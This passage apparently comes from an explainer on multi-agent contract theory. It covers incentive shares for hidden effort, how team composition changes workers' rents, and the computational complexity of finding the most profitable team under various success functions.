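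These examples are consistent with the result about linear contracts because the principal makes the change herself, by removing a worker or choosing a layout. In the fallback example, she needs agent 1 to make the change at his own expense. A share of success cannot induce him to do this because, as Babaioff and colleagues show, an agent paid only for success never chooses a costly action if a more productive one costs him no more. They also prove that the principal never gains by discarding free help when each agent's marginal contribution does not shrink as the others do more, as in a project that needs every subtask to succeed. The fallback violates this condition, since it reduces what agent 2's work adds from 0.9 to 0.41.

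### Risk-averse agents and outside options

A risk-averse agent gets less satisfaction, or *utility*, from each extra unit of money the more he already has. His contract still consists of two payments, so it is still affine. Risk aversion alone does not make base pay worthwhile for the principal.

Suppose the agent's utility from a payment is the square root of the amount, and working lowers his utility by 0.1. The project succeeds with probability 0.5 if he works and never succeeds if he idles. One contract that gets him to work pays 0.16 after success and 0.04 after failure. These payments give him utilities of 0.4 and 0.2. Working raises his chance of the higher payment from 0 to 0.5, so his expected utility from pay rises by 0.1, which offsets the utility he loses by working.

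The principal could instead pay 0.04 after success and nothing after failure. The agent's utilities are then 0.2 and 0. The difference between them is the same, so the agent still works, but the average payment falls from 0.1 to 0.02. This applies the subtraction argument to utility instead of money. It works for any agent who prefers more money to less and cannot do better by refusing the contract.

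Now give the agent an *outside option*, meaning something else he can do if he turns the contract down. Suppose it is worth 0.2 units of utility to him. To accept the contract, he must expect a utility of 0.3 from his pay, so that 0.2 is left after the cost of effort. The principal can provide this in two ways:

| Contract | Payment after success | Payment after failure | Average payment | Principal keeps |
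|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.36 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| With base pay | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Both contracts give the agent an average utility of 0.3 if he works. The linear one is more expensive because it provides that utility only through a large prize that he may not win. A certain payment of 0.09 would be cheaper still, but then he would not work. In the best contract, the payments for success and failure differ just enough to make him work.

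This fits a result of Grossman and Hart, which *Learning Approximately Optimal Contracts* (2018) uses for agents who may be risk-averse. With two outcomes, the optimal contract pays a base wage plus a fraction, between 0 and 1, of the difference in the principal's profit. Here the wage is 0.04 and the fraction is 0.12.

For a single risk-neutral agent, an outside option makes no difference to the result. Suppose the agent whose effort costs 0.25 and gives the project an even chance of success could earn 0.1 elsewhere. A share of 0.5 only covers his effort, so he would refuse it. The principal can add a base payment of 0.1 or raise his share to 0.7. Either way, his average pay is 0.35 and she keeps 0.15. Base pay is no longer wasteful, but it has no advantage over a larger share.

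If the agent has several actions, the larger share might lead him to choose a different one. This cannot hurt the principal as long as his share is at most 1. A larger share makes him care more about the reward, so he chooses an action with at least as much surplus as before. The principal needs to raise his share only until he gets the value of his outside option, and she keeps the rest of the surplus. If even the entire reward would give him less than his outside option, hiring him is not worthwhile.

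In a team, though, an outside option can make the result fail even without risk aversion. Suppose the success probabilities are those in the fallback example, but agent 1 now incurs a cost of 0.0005 to set up the fallback and no cost to go without it. The success function is monotone again. Suppose also that the project cannot go ahead unless agent 1 joins, and that he could earn 0.1 elsewhere.

If the principal pays agent 1 a flat 0.1, he does not set up the fallback. Agent 2 then works for a third of the reward, and the principal keeps 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5. If she has to attract agent 1 with a share instead, it must be at least 0.1/0.91, or about 0.11. When agent 2 works, the fallback raises the chance of success by 0.01, which at that share is worth about 0.0011 to agent 1. This is more than the fallback costs him, so he sets it up. Agent 2 would then need a share of about 0.73. The principal's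 best linear contract leaves agent 2 idle and gives agent 1 a share of 0.201, which earns her about 0.4.

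## How large must the shares be, and who should be hired?

The smallest share that motivates each worker is his cost divided by his marginal contribution, so the principal only has to choose the team. A larger team succeeds more often, but each new member changes the others' marginal contributions and therefore what the principal must pay them.

### What a team costs

Suppose the principal wants exactly the agents in S to work, and each of them adds something to the chance of success. Write mᵢ = f(S) − f(S∖{i}) for agent i's marginal contribution. His share is cᵢ/mᵢ, so the principal expects to keep

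g(S) = (1 − Σᵢ cᵢ/mᵢ) · f(S),

where the sum runs over the agents in S. This is the most she can earn from this team, and her problem is to find the S with the highest g(S).

Agent i expects to receive his share times the chance of success, which is cᵢ f(S)/mᵢ. Since f(S) = mᵢ + f(S∖{i}), this equals

cᵢ + cᵢ f(S∖{i})/mᵢ.

The first term compensates him for his effort. The second is his *rent*, the amount he expects to receive beyond that. It equals his share times the chance that the project succeeds without him. He could expect that much by free-riding while his colleagues work, so he works only if working leaves him with at least as much. If the project cannot succeed without him, his rent is zero.

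The principal's profit is therefore the team's total surplus, f(S) − Σᵢ cᵢ, minus its members' rents. Hiring another agent can raise the surplus and still lower her profit if it raises the rents by more.

The opening example of *Multi-Agent Contracts* adds a second, identical agent to the earlier example, in which one agent's effort costs him 0.25 and gives the project a 0.5 probability of success. As before, the principal keeps 0.25 on average if she hires only one of them. If both work, the project succeeds with probability 0.75. Each agent adds 0.25 to that probability, so each needs the entire reward to cover his cost. Their shares would add up to 2, so the principal would lose 0.75 on average.

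Hiring a second worker raises the probability of success, f, from 0.5 to 0.75 but lowers profit, g, from 0.25 to −0.75. Total surplus is 0.25 with either one worker or two, so the entire fall in profit is rent paid to the workers. A lone worker earns no rent, because the project cannot succeed unless he works. When both work, each could idle and still have a 0.5 chance of collecting his full reward of 1, so each must receive a rent of 0.5.

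### Complements and substitutes

Whether rents rise or fall as a team grows depends on how the agents' efforts combine. Take two projects in the style of Babaioff and colleagues, each with two tasks and one agent per task. A task succeeds with probability 0.8 if its agent works, at a cost of 0.03, and with probability 0.2 if he idles. One project succeeds only if both tasks do, and the other succeeds if either task does. (Both can succeed by luck when nobody works, so f(∅) is not zero here.)

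| Project needs | Agents hired | Chance of success | Share for each | Total surplus | Principal's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both tasks | none | 0.04 | – | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| both tasks | one | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| both tasks | two | 0.64 | 0.0625 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| either task | none | 0.36 | – | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| either task | one | 0.84 | 0.0625 | 0.81 | 0.7875 |
| either task | two | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.48 |

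If the project needs both tasks, an agent's work adds 0.12 to the probability of success when he works alone and 0.48 when his colleague works too. Hiring the second agent therefore cuts the first one's share from 0.25 to 0.0625, and the principal hires both. If either task is enough, an agent adds 0.48 alone but only 0.12 alongside a working colleague, so hiring the second agent quadruples the first one's share. The principal then hires only one agent, because hiring the second would raise total surplus by 0.09 but increase the agents' rents from 0.0225 to 0.42.

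Efforts are *complements* if an agent's marginal contribution grows as others join, and *substitutes* if it shrinks. The success function is called *supermodular* in the first case and *submodular* in the second, and both terms also allow the contribution to stay the same.

The distinction also matters when an agent stops working. Suppose the project needs both tasks and each agent has a share of 0.0625. If one stops, the other's effort adds only 0.12 to the chance of success. That is worth 0.0075 to him, less than his effort cost of 0.03, so he stops too. With substitutes, each remaining agent's effort adds more to the chance of success when a colleague stops, so the old shares are still large enough.

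This property of substitutes depends on each agent having only one way to work. Dütting and colleagues show this with an example of an agent who can choose between a low-effort and a high-effort action. A share of 0.32 gets him to take the high-effort action while his colleague works, but only the low-effort one if the colleague stops. One agent's idleness therefore makes the other do less, even though the success function is submodular.

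### How the team grows with the stakes

Now let success be worth v to the principal instead of 1. Babaioff and colleagues ask how her best team changes as v rises, for agents with equal costs and equally difficult tasks. If every task must succeed for the project to succeed, she hires nobody below a certain v and everybody above it. If any one task is enough, she adds agents one at a time as v rises.

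In their two-agent example, effort costs 1 and raises a task's chance of success from 1/4 to 3/4. When the project needs both tasks, the principal hires nobody if v is below 6 and both agents if it is above 6. When either task is enough, she hires one agent once v passes about 5.8 and the second once it passes about 102.7. If she could observe effort and reimburse its cost, she would hire the second agent once v passed 8.

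The best choice jumps from hiring nobody to hiring everybody because an agent's expected pay is his cost times f(S)/mᵢ. When the project needs every task, one idle agent divides the chance of success by 3, however many of his colleagues work, so f(S)/mᵢ is always 1.5. Each new agent adds 1.5 to the expected wage bill and triples the chance of success, so if the first agent is worth hiring, the next is worth even more.

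When either task is enough for success, hiring a second agent cuts the first agent's marginal contribution from 3/8 to 1/8. The principal must then promise each agent 8 after success, instead of promising 8/3 to a single agent.

Even when agents' efforts are complements, the principal may hire only some of them. In an example from Babaioff and colleagues, the project succeeds with probability 0.1, 0.4 or 0.9 when zero, one or two agents work, and each agent's effort costs 1. The second agent adds more than the first, yet the principal hires exactly one if v is between about 4.44 and 4.53. Hiring the second agent raises the expected pay per agent, because each then accounts for a smaller fraction of the team's probability of success, 0.5/0.9 instead of 0.3/0.4. Babaioff and colleagues prove that the principal hires everybody or nobody if efforts are complements and this fraction never falls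 as the team grows.

Substitutes do not always lead to gradual hiring either. In another of their examples, four successive agents add 0.4, 0.399, 0.101 and 0.099 to the probability of success. Hiring the third cuts everyone's marginal contribution to about a quarter of what it was, which makes the whole team far more expensive, while hiring the fourth hardly reduces that contribution further. The principal therefore goes straight from two agents to four once success is worth about 182 times the cost of effort.

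When the agents differ, the principal may hire a worse worker instead of a better one. In a third example, effort costs 1 and success is worth 200. Agent 1 alone succeeds with probability 0.95, while agents 2 and 3 each succeed alone with probability 0.01. Agents 1 and 3 together succeed with probability 0.9901, and agents 2 and 3 with probability 0.99. If the principal could see effort, she would hire agents 1 and 3.

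Because she can't, she hires agents 2 and 3. Agent 3 adds 0.98 to the probability of success that agent 2 achieves alone, so a payment of about 1.02 is enough to make him work. He would need almost 25 to work alongside agent 1, who is so likely to succeed alone that agent 3 adds only 0.0401. The principal's profit is about 196 with agents 2 and 3 and about 172 with agents 1 and 3. Babaioff and colleagues prove that, when costs are equal, the principal never hires a less productive agent ahead of a more productive one if the more productive one also raises his colleagues' marginal contributions more.

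### The gap between surplus and profit

If the principal could see effort, she would reimburse each agent's cost, keep the entire surplus, and choose the team that maximizes it. Babaioff and colleagues divide this surplus by her profit when effort is hidden, and call the largest ratio over all v the *price of unobservability*. With n agents whose efforts are substitutes, it is at most 2n, and in some cases it is at least n/2. With complements, it has no upper limit.

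For a project that needs n equally difficult tasks, the price is

(δ/γ)ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 − γ/δ,

where δ is a task's chance of success with effort and γ its chance without. With δ = 0.8 and γ = 0.2, this is 4.75 for two agents and 256.75 for five. The ratio is highest at the value of v where the principal is just about to start hiring. With hidden effort she still earns no more than she would by employing nobody and hoping that every task succeeds by luck. With visible effort she would already have everybody at work.

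The principal has to compare the cost of monitoring with the amount it would save her, so the ratios alone don't support Babaioff and colleagues' conclusion that she has more reason to invest in monitoring when efforts are complements. In the two projects with costs of 0.03, monitoring can save her more when either task is enough. Her loss from hidden effort then reaches 0.42 once v passes about 3.56. If the project needs both tasks, her loss never exceeds 0.02, whatever success is worth, because the two agents' rents come to only 0.02. That project's ratio of 4.75 occurs when success is worth only about 0.13, and she earns 0.005 instead of 0.025.

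The size of the gap also depends on which teams the principal's profit is compared with. Suppose each of ten agents adds 0.1 to the chance of success, at a cost of 0.05, whatever the others do. If all ten work, the surplus is 0.5. But each agent needs half the reward to be willing to work, and hiring two would leave the principal nothing. The principal therefore hires one and keeps 0.05, a tenth of that surplus. Dütting and colleagues prove that this is the largest possible gap when agents either work or idle: the ratio of the highest surplus to the principal's highest profit is at most the number of agents. Their proof requires only that f be *subadditive*, meaning that two groups working together never have a higher chance of success than the sum of their separate chances.

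Most of this tenfold gap comes from teams that the principal could not pay out of the reward. At most two agents can each receive half of it, and two agents produce a surplus of 0.1, which is only twice her profit. Aharoni, Hoefer and Talgam-Cohen (2025) prove in *Welfare and Beyond in Multi-Agent Contracts* that the best surplus among teams whose shares add up to at most 1 is at most 5 times the principal's best profit, for any submodular f and any number of agents.

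The ratio can be as high as 4 even when the agents' contributions simply add up. Suppose each of a hundred agents adds 0.01 to the probability of success at a cost of 0.0001, and so needs 1% of the reward. Employing all of them produces a surplus of 0.99 but leaves the principal with nothing. She does best with fifty, who succeed half the time and take half the reward, which leaves her with 0.25.

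The contrast between substitutes and complements remains when the benchmark changes. Aharoni and colleagues find that the ratio is still unbounded for supermodular functions. For subadditive functions that are not submodular, it can grow roughly as the square root of the number of agents.

The principal can sometimes reduce her loss by having agents randomize between working and idling. *Mixed Strategies in Combinatorial Agency* (2014) shows that this never multiplies her profit by more than the price of unobservability, because she can't earn more when effort is hidden than when she observes it. If the agents are identical or their efforts are substitutes, the gain is at most a factor of n.

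### When agents choose how hard to work

When an agent can only work or idle, a threshold share is enough to make him work, and paying him more gains the principal nothing. If he chooses how hard to work, every change in his share changes his effort, and his colleagues react to that change. *Incentive Design with Spillovers* (Dasaratha, Golub and Shah, 2026) studies such teams. In the simplest version, agent i chooses an effort aᵢ ≥ 0 at a cost of aᵢ²/2, and the efforts together determine the quality of the team's work, which determines the chance of success. The principal still pays nothing for failure, by the subtraction argument.

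For example, suppose a project succeeds if either of two agents completes his task, and aᵢ is the chance that agent i does so. The probability of success is a₁ + a₂ − a₁a₂. An extra unit of effort by agent 1 raises this probability by 1 − a₂, so with a share α₁ he works until his marginal cost, a₁, equals his marginal gain, α₁(1 − a₂). Agent 2 does the same. If both shares are 0.2, both efforts are about 0.167. If the principal raises agent 1's share to 0.3, agent 1's effort rises to about 0.255, and agent 2's falls to about 0.149 even though his own contract has not changed.

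When efforts are complements, raising one agent's share instead leads the other to work harder. If the chance of success is a₁ + a₂ + a₁a₂, shares of 0.2 lead to efforts of 0.25 each. Raising agent 1's share to 0.3 increases his effort to about 0.383 and agent 2's to about 0.277, even though agent 2's share stays at 0.2.

Dasaratha and colleagues derive a condition that an optimal contract must satisfy if the agents' efforts vary smoothly with their pay. For every agent who receives anything, the product of three quantities must be the same:

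productivity × centrality × responsiveness.

An agent's productivity is how much a little more of his effort improves the team's work. His responsiveness is how strongly he reacts to extra pay, which depends on how much he values the money and how quickly extra effort gets harder for him. If productivity multiplied by responsiveness were higher for one agent than for another, the principal could shift a little pay from the second to the first and get better work for the same money.

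An agent's centrality measures the effect of motivating him once everyone has reacted. When he works harder, his colleagues adjust their efforts, then everybody responds to those adjustments, and so on. His centrality adds up all these changes in effort, weighting each by the productivity of the agent who makes it. It depends on both the contract and the technology, because an agent who is paid more for success has more to gain when a colleague makes the agent's own effort more valuable.

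These reactions can reverse the ranking of pay. In a numerical example with four risk-averse agents, two are twice as productive on their own as the other two, who do twice as much to complement their colleagues. The optimal contract pays the individually productive pair about sixteen times as much as the collaborative pair when complementarities are weak, but pays the collaborative pair much more when complementarities are strong.

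How unequal the shares should be also depends on how easily one agent's effort can replace another's. Economists measure this by the *elasticity of substitution*, which is near zero if the weakest effort limits the whole team and grows as efforts become more interchangeable. For a standard family of production functions with risk-neutral agents, Dasaratha and colleagues show that optimal pay is proportional to an agent's weight in production raised to the power of this elasticity. An agent with twice the weight of a colleague earns twice as much if the elasticity is 1, and eight times as much if it is 3. As the elasticity approaches zero, the agents' pay approaches equality. Similarly, in the two-task projects, the principal gives two equal shares if she needs both tasks and pays only one agent if either is enough.

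In the model, the principal never loses when two agents' efforts complement each other more strongly, but the agents themselves can. Dasaratha and colleagues give an example in which agents 2 and 3 both work well with agent 1, but agent 3 initially complements the others too little for the principal to pay him. As agents 2 and 3 become better at working together, she starts to pay agent 3 and at first reduces agent 2's share. Agent 2 can then be better off working less well with agent 3, even though the principal would earn less.

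## How hard is it to find the best team?

Each team has a cheapest contract, so the principal only has to find the team with the highest profit g(S). The profit from one team is quick to compute, because it requires only f(S) and the chance of success with each member left out in turn. But checking every team is slow, because 30 agents can form more than a billion teams, and each further agent doubles the number. Computer scientists therefore look for algorithms that find the best team, or one that earns nearly as much, in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

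Even writing down f can take 2ⁿ numbers, so papers usually assume that the principal can ask questions about it instead. In a *value query*, she names a group of agents and learns its chance of success. In a *demand query*, she sets a hypothetical price for each agent and learns which group has the highest chance of success minus total price. For example, suppose she sets prices of 0.2 and 0.35 for the two agents who succeed with probability 0.5 and 0.4 alone and 0.8 together. The answer is agent 1 by himself, since he gives 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, while the pair gives 0.8 − 0.55 = 0.25. Demand queries are more powerful than value queries. Feldman explains that a polynomial number of demand queries can always replace a value query, but under standard assumptions, a polynomial number of value queries cannot replace a demand query for many kinds of f.

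An algorithm has an *approximation factor* of γ if the principal's profit from the best team is never more than γ times the profit from the team the algorithm finds. A factor of 2, for example, guarantees the principal at least half of the highest possible profit.

### When contributions simply add up

A success function is *additive* if each agent adds a fixed amount vᵢ to the chance of success, regardless of who else works. His share, cᵢ/vᵢ, is then also fixed. Dütting and colleagues prove that finding the best team is NP-hard even in this case. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists do not believe.

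Their proof starts from PARTITION, the question of whether a list of whole numbers divides into two groups with the same sum. Take the numbers 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6. For each number w, create an agent who adds w to the principal's expected reward at a cost of w²/6. (Dividing all rewards and costs by 6 turns the contributions into probabilities and does not change which team is best.) Each agent's share is his cost divided by his contribution, or w/6, so the three shares are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. A team whose numbers add up to x takes x/6 of the reward and leaves the principal with

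(1 − x/6) · x.

This is 4/3 when x is 2 or 4, and it peaks at 3/2 when x is 3, half of the total. The principal can earn 3/2 by hiring agent 3 alone or agents 1 and 2 together, and these two teams solve PARTITION because their numbers have equal sums. The numbers 1, 1 and 4 also add up to 6, but no group of them adds up to 3, so the most she can earn from those agents is 4/3. So anyone who could always find the best team could solve any case of PARTITION by checking that team's profit.

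A team that narrowly misses the halfway point earns almost as much as one that hits it, so the principal can get close to the highest profit by rounding contributions. Suppose she is willing to give up a fraction ε of that profit. Let b be the largest contribution of anyone in the best team. She doesn't know b, but it has at most n possible values, so she can try them all. For each value, she leaves out the agents who contribute more than b and rounds the remaining contributions down to multiples of εb/n. She then finds, for each possible rounded total, the team that reaches it with the smallest sum of shares.

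She can build these teams one agent at a time. The cheapest team from the first ten agents that reaches a given total either leaves out the tenth or adds him to the cheapest team from the first nine that reaches the remainder. At the end she picks the most profitable team on her list.

Rounding lowers each agent's contribution by at most εb/n, so it lowers a team's total by at most εb. Since the best team contributes at least b, the principal loses at most a fraction ε of her profit. With 100 agents and ε = 0.01, she considers about a million rounded totals for each guess of b, compared with about 10³⁰ teams. An algorithm like this, whose running time is polynomial in both n and 1/ε, is called a *fully polynomial-time approximation scheme*, or FPTAS.

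The older model with subtasks has a similar range of difficulty. Ezra and colleagues recount that the best team is easy to find if every subtask must succeed. If one success is enough, the problem is NP-hard but has an FPTAS.

### Why adding agents one by one can fail

Starting with the most profitable single agent and adding people as long as profit rises can produce a team far worse than the best one, even when f is additive. Suppose one agent adds 0.5 to the chance of success but needs 90% of the reward, while a hundred others add 0.005 each and need only 0.1% each. The big agent alone earns the principal 0.05, about ten times as much as any small one. Once she has hired him, adding a small agent changes her profit to 0.099 × 0.505, slightly less than 0.05, so she stops. Hiring only the hundred small agents would have earned her 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

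With a submodular f, where an agent never adds more as others join, the shares also depend on the team. Good algorithms exist for maximizing submodular functions, but the principal wants to maximize g, which need not be submodular even when f is. In the earlier example from Babaioff and colleagues, the principal goes straight from two agents to four. If effort costs 1 and success is worth 190, her profit is about 147.8 with two agents, 144.3 with three and 149.4 with four. The third agent lowers her profit and the fourth raises it, although the fourth adds less to the chance of success than the third.

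### Square-root prices

Dütting and colleagues get around this by working with f and using demand queries to find agents who add a lot relative to their cost. Let S* be the best team. Suppose for now that the principal knows its chance of success, F = f(S*), but not its members. Suppose also that no single agent matters much.

She sets agent i's price at ½√(cᵢF) and makes a demand query. At these prices, the best team cannot be very expensive. Its members' shares cᵢ/mᵢ add up to at most 1, since otherwise the team would lose money. Their marginal contributions mᵢ add up to at most F, because f is submodular. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

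(Σ √cᵢ)² ≤ (Σ cᵢ/mᵢ) · (Σ mᵢ) ≤ F,

where the sums run over S*. The prices of S* therefore add up to at most F/2, which leaves it with a score of at least F/2 in the demand query. The answer to the query is some group T that scores at least as well, so T succeeds with probability at least F/2. Every member of T also adds at least his price, because dropping him would otherwise improve the score.

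But paying everyone in T may take too much of the reward. In the example with the hundred agents who each add 0.01 at a cost of 0.0001, the best team has fifty agents, so F is 0.5 and each price is about 0.0035. Each agent adds more than their price, so T contains all hundred, and paying them would take the entire reward.

The principal therefore drops members of T, in any order, until the chance of success has fallen to about F/8. Dropping people cannot reduce what the others add when f is submodular, so each agent in the remaining group U still adds at least ½√(cᵢF). As f(U) is at most F/8, this implies

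cᵢ/mᵢ ≤ mᵢ / (2f(U)).

The contributions in U add up to at most f(U), so the shares add up to at most ½, and the principal keeps at least half of the reward. In the example, she ends up with six agents and a profit of 0.94 × 0.06, or about 0.056, compared with 0.25 from the best team.

The argument so far assumes that the principal knows F and that no single agent matters a great deal. She does not know F, but she can try a series of guesses, each a little larger than the last, and keep the best result. Some agents may also matter a great deal. An agent who needs more than half the reward when working alone needs at least as much in a team, so the best team has at most one such member. The principal covers this case by comparing her candidate team with the best single agent.

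After allowing for all this, Dütting and colleagues obtain a factor of 258. With value queries alone, the factor is 642.7, because the principal can then only approximate the answers to her demand queries. A guarantee of 1/258 of the highest profit has little practical use, but the result was important because the guarantee does not get worse as the number of agents grows.

The guarantee is now much better. In *Settling the Complexity Landscape of Multi-Agent Contracts with Binary Actions*, published in September 2026, Feldman, Schlesinger and Shani reduce the two factors to 3.287 and 6.128. They set the prices at √(cᵢx) and try many values of x. If everyone in a group U adds at least his price, his share is at most mᵢ/x, so the shares add up to at most f(U)/x. The principal's profit is then at least

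(1 − f(U)/x) · f(U),

which is largest when f(U) is x/2. They therefore drop agents until the chance of success is as close as possible to x/2, instead of going down to a small fraction of F. For the hundred agents, x = 0.98 leads to a team of 49 and a profit of 0.51 × 0.49 = 0.2499, almost exactly the best possible.

Ezra and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm with value queries can guarantee more than 70% of the highest profit for every submodular f. Dütting and colleagues prove that even with demand queries, getting within a factor of 1.03 of the highest profit can take exponentially many queries. In their example, a hidden special group contains about a fifth of the agents. Any group of this size is certain to succeed, but members of the special group add slightly more when they work together, so they need about 21% of the reward in total, while a typical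 group of the same size needs about 25%. To get within a factor of 1.03, the principal has to find a group that is no larger than the special one and includes more than half of its members.

### Between additive and submodular

Many problems that are hard for submodular functions become easy under a stronger condition called *gross substitutes*. It requires that, when some agents' prices rise in a demand query, the principal can still make a best choice that includes everyone she chose before whose price has not risen. She can then answer a demand query by repeatedly adding the agent who contributes most after subtracting his price, until nobody is worth adding. An algorithm can therefore achieve the factor of 3.287 with only value queries. Feldman's 2025 survey listed as open whether an algorithm could get arbitrarily close to the best team under gross substitutes. Feldman, Schlesinger and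 Shani prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can, unless P = NP.

Their proof uses projects with slots, where each agent can fill at most one slot and the team always chooses the arrangement with the highest total value. Suppose one slot is worth 3 if Dana fills it and 2 if Alex does, and Alex can instead fill another slot worth 1. When both work, the total is 4. If Dana idles, Alex moves to her slot and the total is 2, so Dana adds only 2. Without Alex on the team, she would add 3. Hiring Alex therefore raises the share that Dana needs by half, even though they fill different slots.

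Feldman, Schlesinger and Shani use this effect to encode the problem of dividing the points of a network into two sides so that as many links as possible run between them. Each point has two agents like Alex, one for each side, and the principal does best to hire one of them. Each link has two agents like Dana. If the link runs between the sides, only one of its agents has a possible replacement and needs the larger share; otherwise, both agents have possible replacements and need the larger share. The cheapest team therefore corresponds to the division with the most links between the sides, and even approximating that maximum number of links arbitrarily well is NP-hard.

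The principal can do better if f is a *weighted matroid rank function*. Here each agent has a fixed weight, a rule determines which groups contain no redundant members, and f(S) is the largest total weight of such a group within S. For example, a firm may have several departments, each with a limited number of desks, so it can use only the best few workers in each. The principal never needs to hire a redundant agent, and in a team without redundancy each agent adds his own weight, so his share is fixed, as in the additive case.

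For departments with desks, Feldman, Schlesinger and Shani find an FPTAS. For all matroid rank functions, they get within any fraction ε of the best profit, and the power of n in the running time does not depend on ε. But the time may rise steeply as ε shrinks, and they prove that no FPTAS exists when the principal learns about f through queries. As in the PARTITION proof, they choose costs that make profit peak at one exact total weight.

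Finding the best team can be much harder without submodularity, as *ultra* functions show. These functions satisfy an exchange condition similar to that of gross substitutes, but an agent may add more as others join. A monotone function has gross substitutes exactly when it is both ultra and submodular. Feldman, Schlesinger and Shani prove that, for ultra functions, polynomially many queries cannot guarantee an approximation factor that grows more slowly than exponentially in n.

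In their construction for four agents, each agent has a cost of 1/6. One agent alone succeeds with probability 1/12, three or more with 2/3, and a pair with 1/6, except for one odd pair that succeeds with only 1/12. In a team of three without the odd pair, each member adds 1/2 and needs a third of the reward, so the principal keeps nothing. If the team contains the odd pair, the member outside that pair adds 7/12 and needs only 2/7, which leaves the principal 1/21 of the reward, or about 0.03 on average. No other team earns her anything. With 40 agents, the odd group is one of about 138 billion groups of 20, and the principal can find it with a value query only if she asks about that exact group.

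### Beyond submodular functions

Some guarantees also hold for *XOS* functions, a wider class than the submodular ones. An XOS function is the maximum of several additive functions. For example, a project might have several possible plans, each giving every agent a fixed contribution, and the team follows the plan that suits it best. Unlike with submodular functions, dropping an agent can make the others less useful, since the team may switch plans. Dütting and colleagues therefore drop agents in a particular order, always removing the one whose contribution has shrunk most relative to its starting value. They prove that at some point each remaining agent still adds at least half of their original contribution. This is enough for the factor of 258, as long as the principal can make demand queries.

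Ezra and colleagues show that no algorithm using only polynomially many value queries can guarantee a constant fraction of the highest profit. With n agents, the guaranteed fraction can be at most 4/n^(1/6). This bound limits algorithms only when there are more than 4,096 agents, and for a million agents it is still 0.4.

For subadditive functions, where two groups together never have a higher chance of success than the sum of their separate chances, even with demand queries the best factor that an algorithm can guarantee grows at least as fast as √n. Hiring the best single agent guarantees a factor of n, and the best possible factor between these two bounds is unknown.

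Dütting and colleagues point out that the functions in their proof are close to submodular, differing from a submodular function by at most about 3% when there are 10,000 agents. Before the rewards are scaled to probabilities, an ordinary team of 5,001 agents brings in 104, and each member adds 1 to what the others would bring in. One hidden team of the same size brings in 105, and each of its members adds 2. Effort costs 0.0002 per agent, so motivating the ordinary team takes slightly more than the whole reward, while motivating the hidden team takes only half. The principal can earn about 52 from the hidden team and no more than about 3 from any other. Because the agents' shares depend on small differences between values of f, an error of 1% in f can lead her to choose a far worse team.

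Finding the best team is also hard for supermodular functions, where an agent never adds less as others join. Feldman reports that no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a constant-factor approximation for them unless P = NP, even with both kinds of query.

### One agent with many actions

The difficulty changes when a single agent chooses any combination of n actions. As in the earlier example with three actions, the principal has only one share to set, and her best choice is always a *critical share*, at which the agent switches from one set of actions to another. For a switch from S′ to S, it is

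(c(S) − c(S′)) / (f(S) − f(S′)),

the extra cost divided by the extra chance of success. (Feldman's survey prints this fraction upside down in one place but uses it correctly in the algorithm.)

The principal can find all the critical shares by starting with the sets of actions the agent would choose at shares of 0 and 1. If these sets differ, she computes the share at which he is indifferent between them and checks what he would choose there. If he would choose a third set, she repeats the procedure on both sides of that share. His choice at a given share is the answer to a demand query in which each action's price is its cost divided by the share. The search is fast if demand queries are easy to answer and there are few critical shares.

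Gross substitutes satisfy both conditions. Feldman gives an example with three actions that cost 0.0125, 0.0375 and 0.125 and, taken alone, succeed with probability 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Actions 1 and 2 together succeed with probability 0.55, and all three with 0.8. As the agent's share rises, the agent takes action 1 at 0.05, switches to action 2 at 0.1, adds action 1 back at 0.25, and adds action 3 at 0.5. The principal's best share is 0.1, which earns her 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

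An action can disappear and return, but only a limited number of times. With gross substitutes, each switch either adds an action or replaces one with a more expensive one. If the actions are ranked from 1 to n, from lowest to highest cost, the sum of the ranks of those the agent takes rises by at least 1 at every switch and can never exceed n(n + 1)/2. With 20 actions there are therefore at most 210 critical shares, although the agent has more than a million sets to choose from.

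A submodular function, by contrast, can have a critical share for every nonempty set of actions. The table below compares the best possible polynomial-time guarantees for the two problems. Some of the negative results assume P ≠ NP.

| Success function | Team whose members work or idle | One agent with many actions |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | arbitrarily close to the best | exact |
| Gross substitutes | factor 3.287, not arbitrarily close | exact |
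| Ultra | no subexponential factor | exact |
| Supermodular | no constant factor | exact |
| Submodular | factor 6.128, or 3.287 with demand queries | no constant factor, but arbitrarily close with demand queries |
| XOS | constant factor only with demand queries | no factor much below √n, but arbitrarily close with demand queries |

Finding a good team is sometimes easier than finding a good contract for one agent. With a submodular function and only value queries, the principal can get within a constant factor of the best team, but not of the best contract for one agent. She can easily compute what any given team would earn her, whereas predicting which actions a single agent will choose can be NP-hard. Demand queries remove that obstacle because they return the actions he would choose.

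If each member of a team has several actions, both difficulties arise together. An algorithm can still get within a constant factor of the optimum for submodular functions if it can use both kinds of query. For departments with desks, an FPTAS exists when agents can only work or idle, but no algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the optimum when they have more actions.

### Budgets, equal pay and several projects

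Now suppose the agents' shares can total at most a budget B. Feldman surveys results showing that, when each agent either works or idles, a constant-factor approximation is still possible for XOS functions with both kinds of query. This holds whether the principal wants to maximize her profit, the chance of success or the total surplus. An algorithm for any of these goals under one budget can be turned into an algorithm for any other goal and budget, with a constant-factor loss.

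The loss from the budget itself grows roughly in proportion to 1/B, except where the budget is too small to motivate some valuable agent at all. The hundred agents who each add 0.01 to the chance of success and need 1% of the reward are certain to succeed if the principal spends the whole reward on them. With a budget of 10%, she can hire only ten, and the chance of success falls to 0.1. Her highest profit falls less, from 0.25 to 0.09, because even without a budget she would maximize profit by spending only half the reward.

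Budgets limit approximation algorithms much more when each agent has several actions. No polynomial-time algorithm can then guarantee any finite approximation factor for submodular functions, even with demand queries. A constant factor is still possible for gross substitutes functions, and additive functions still have an FPTAS.

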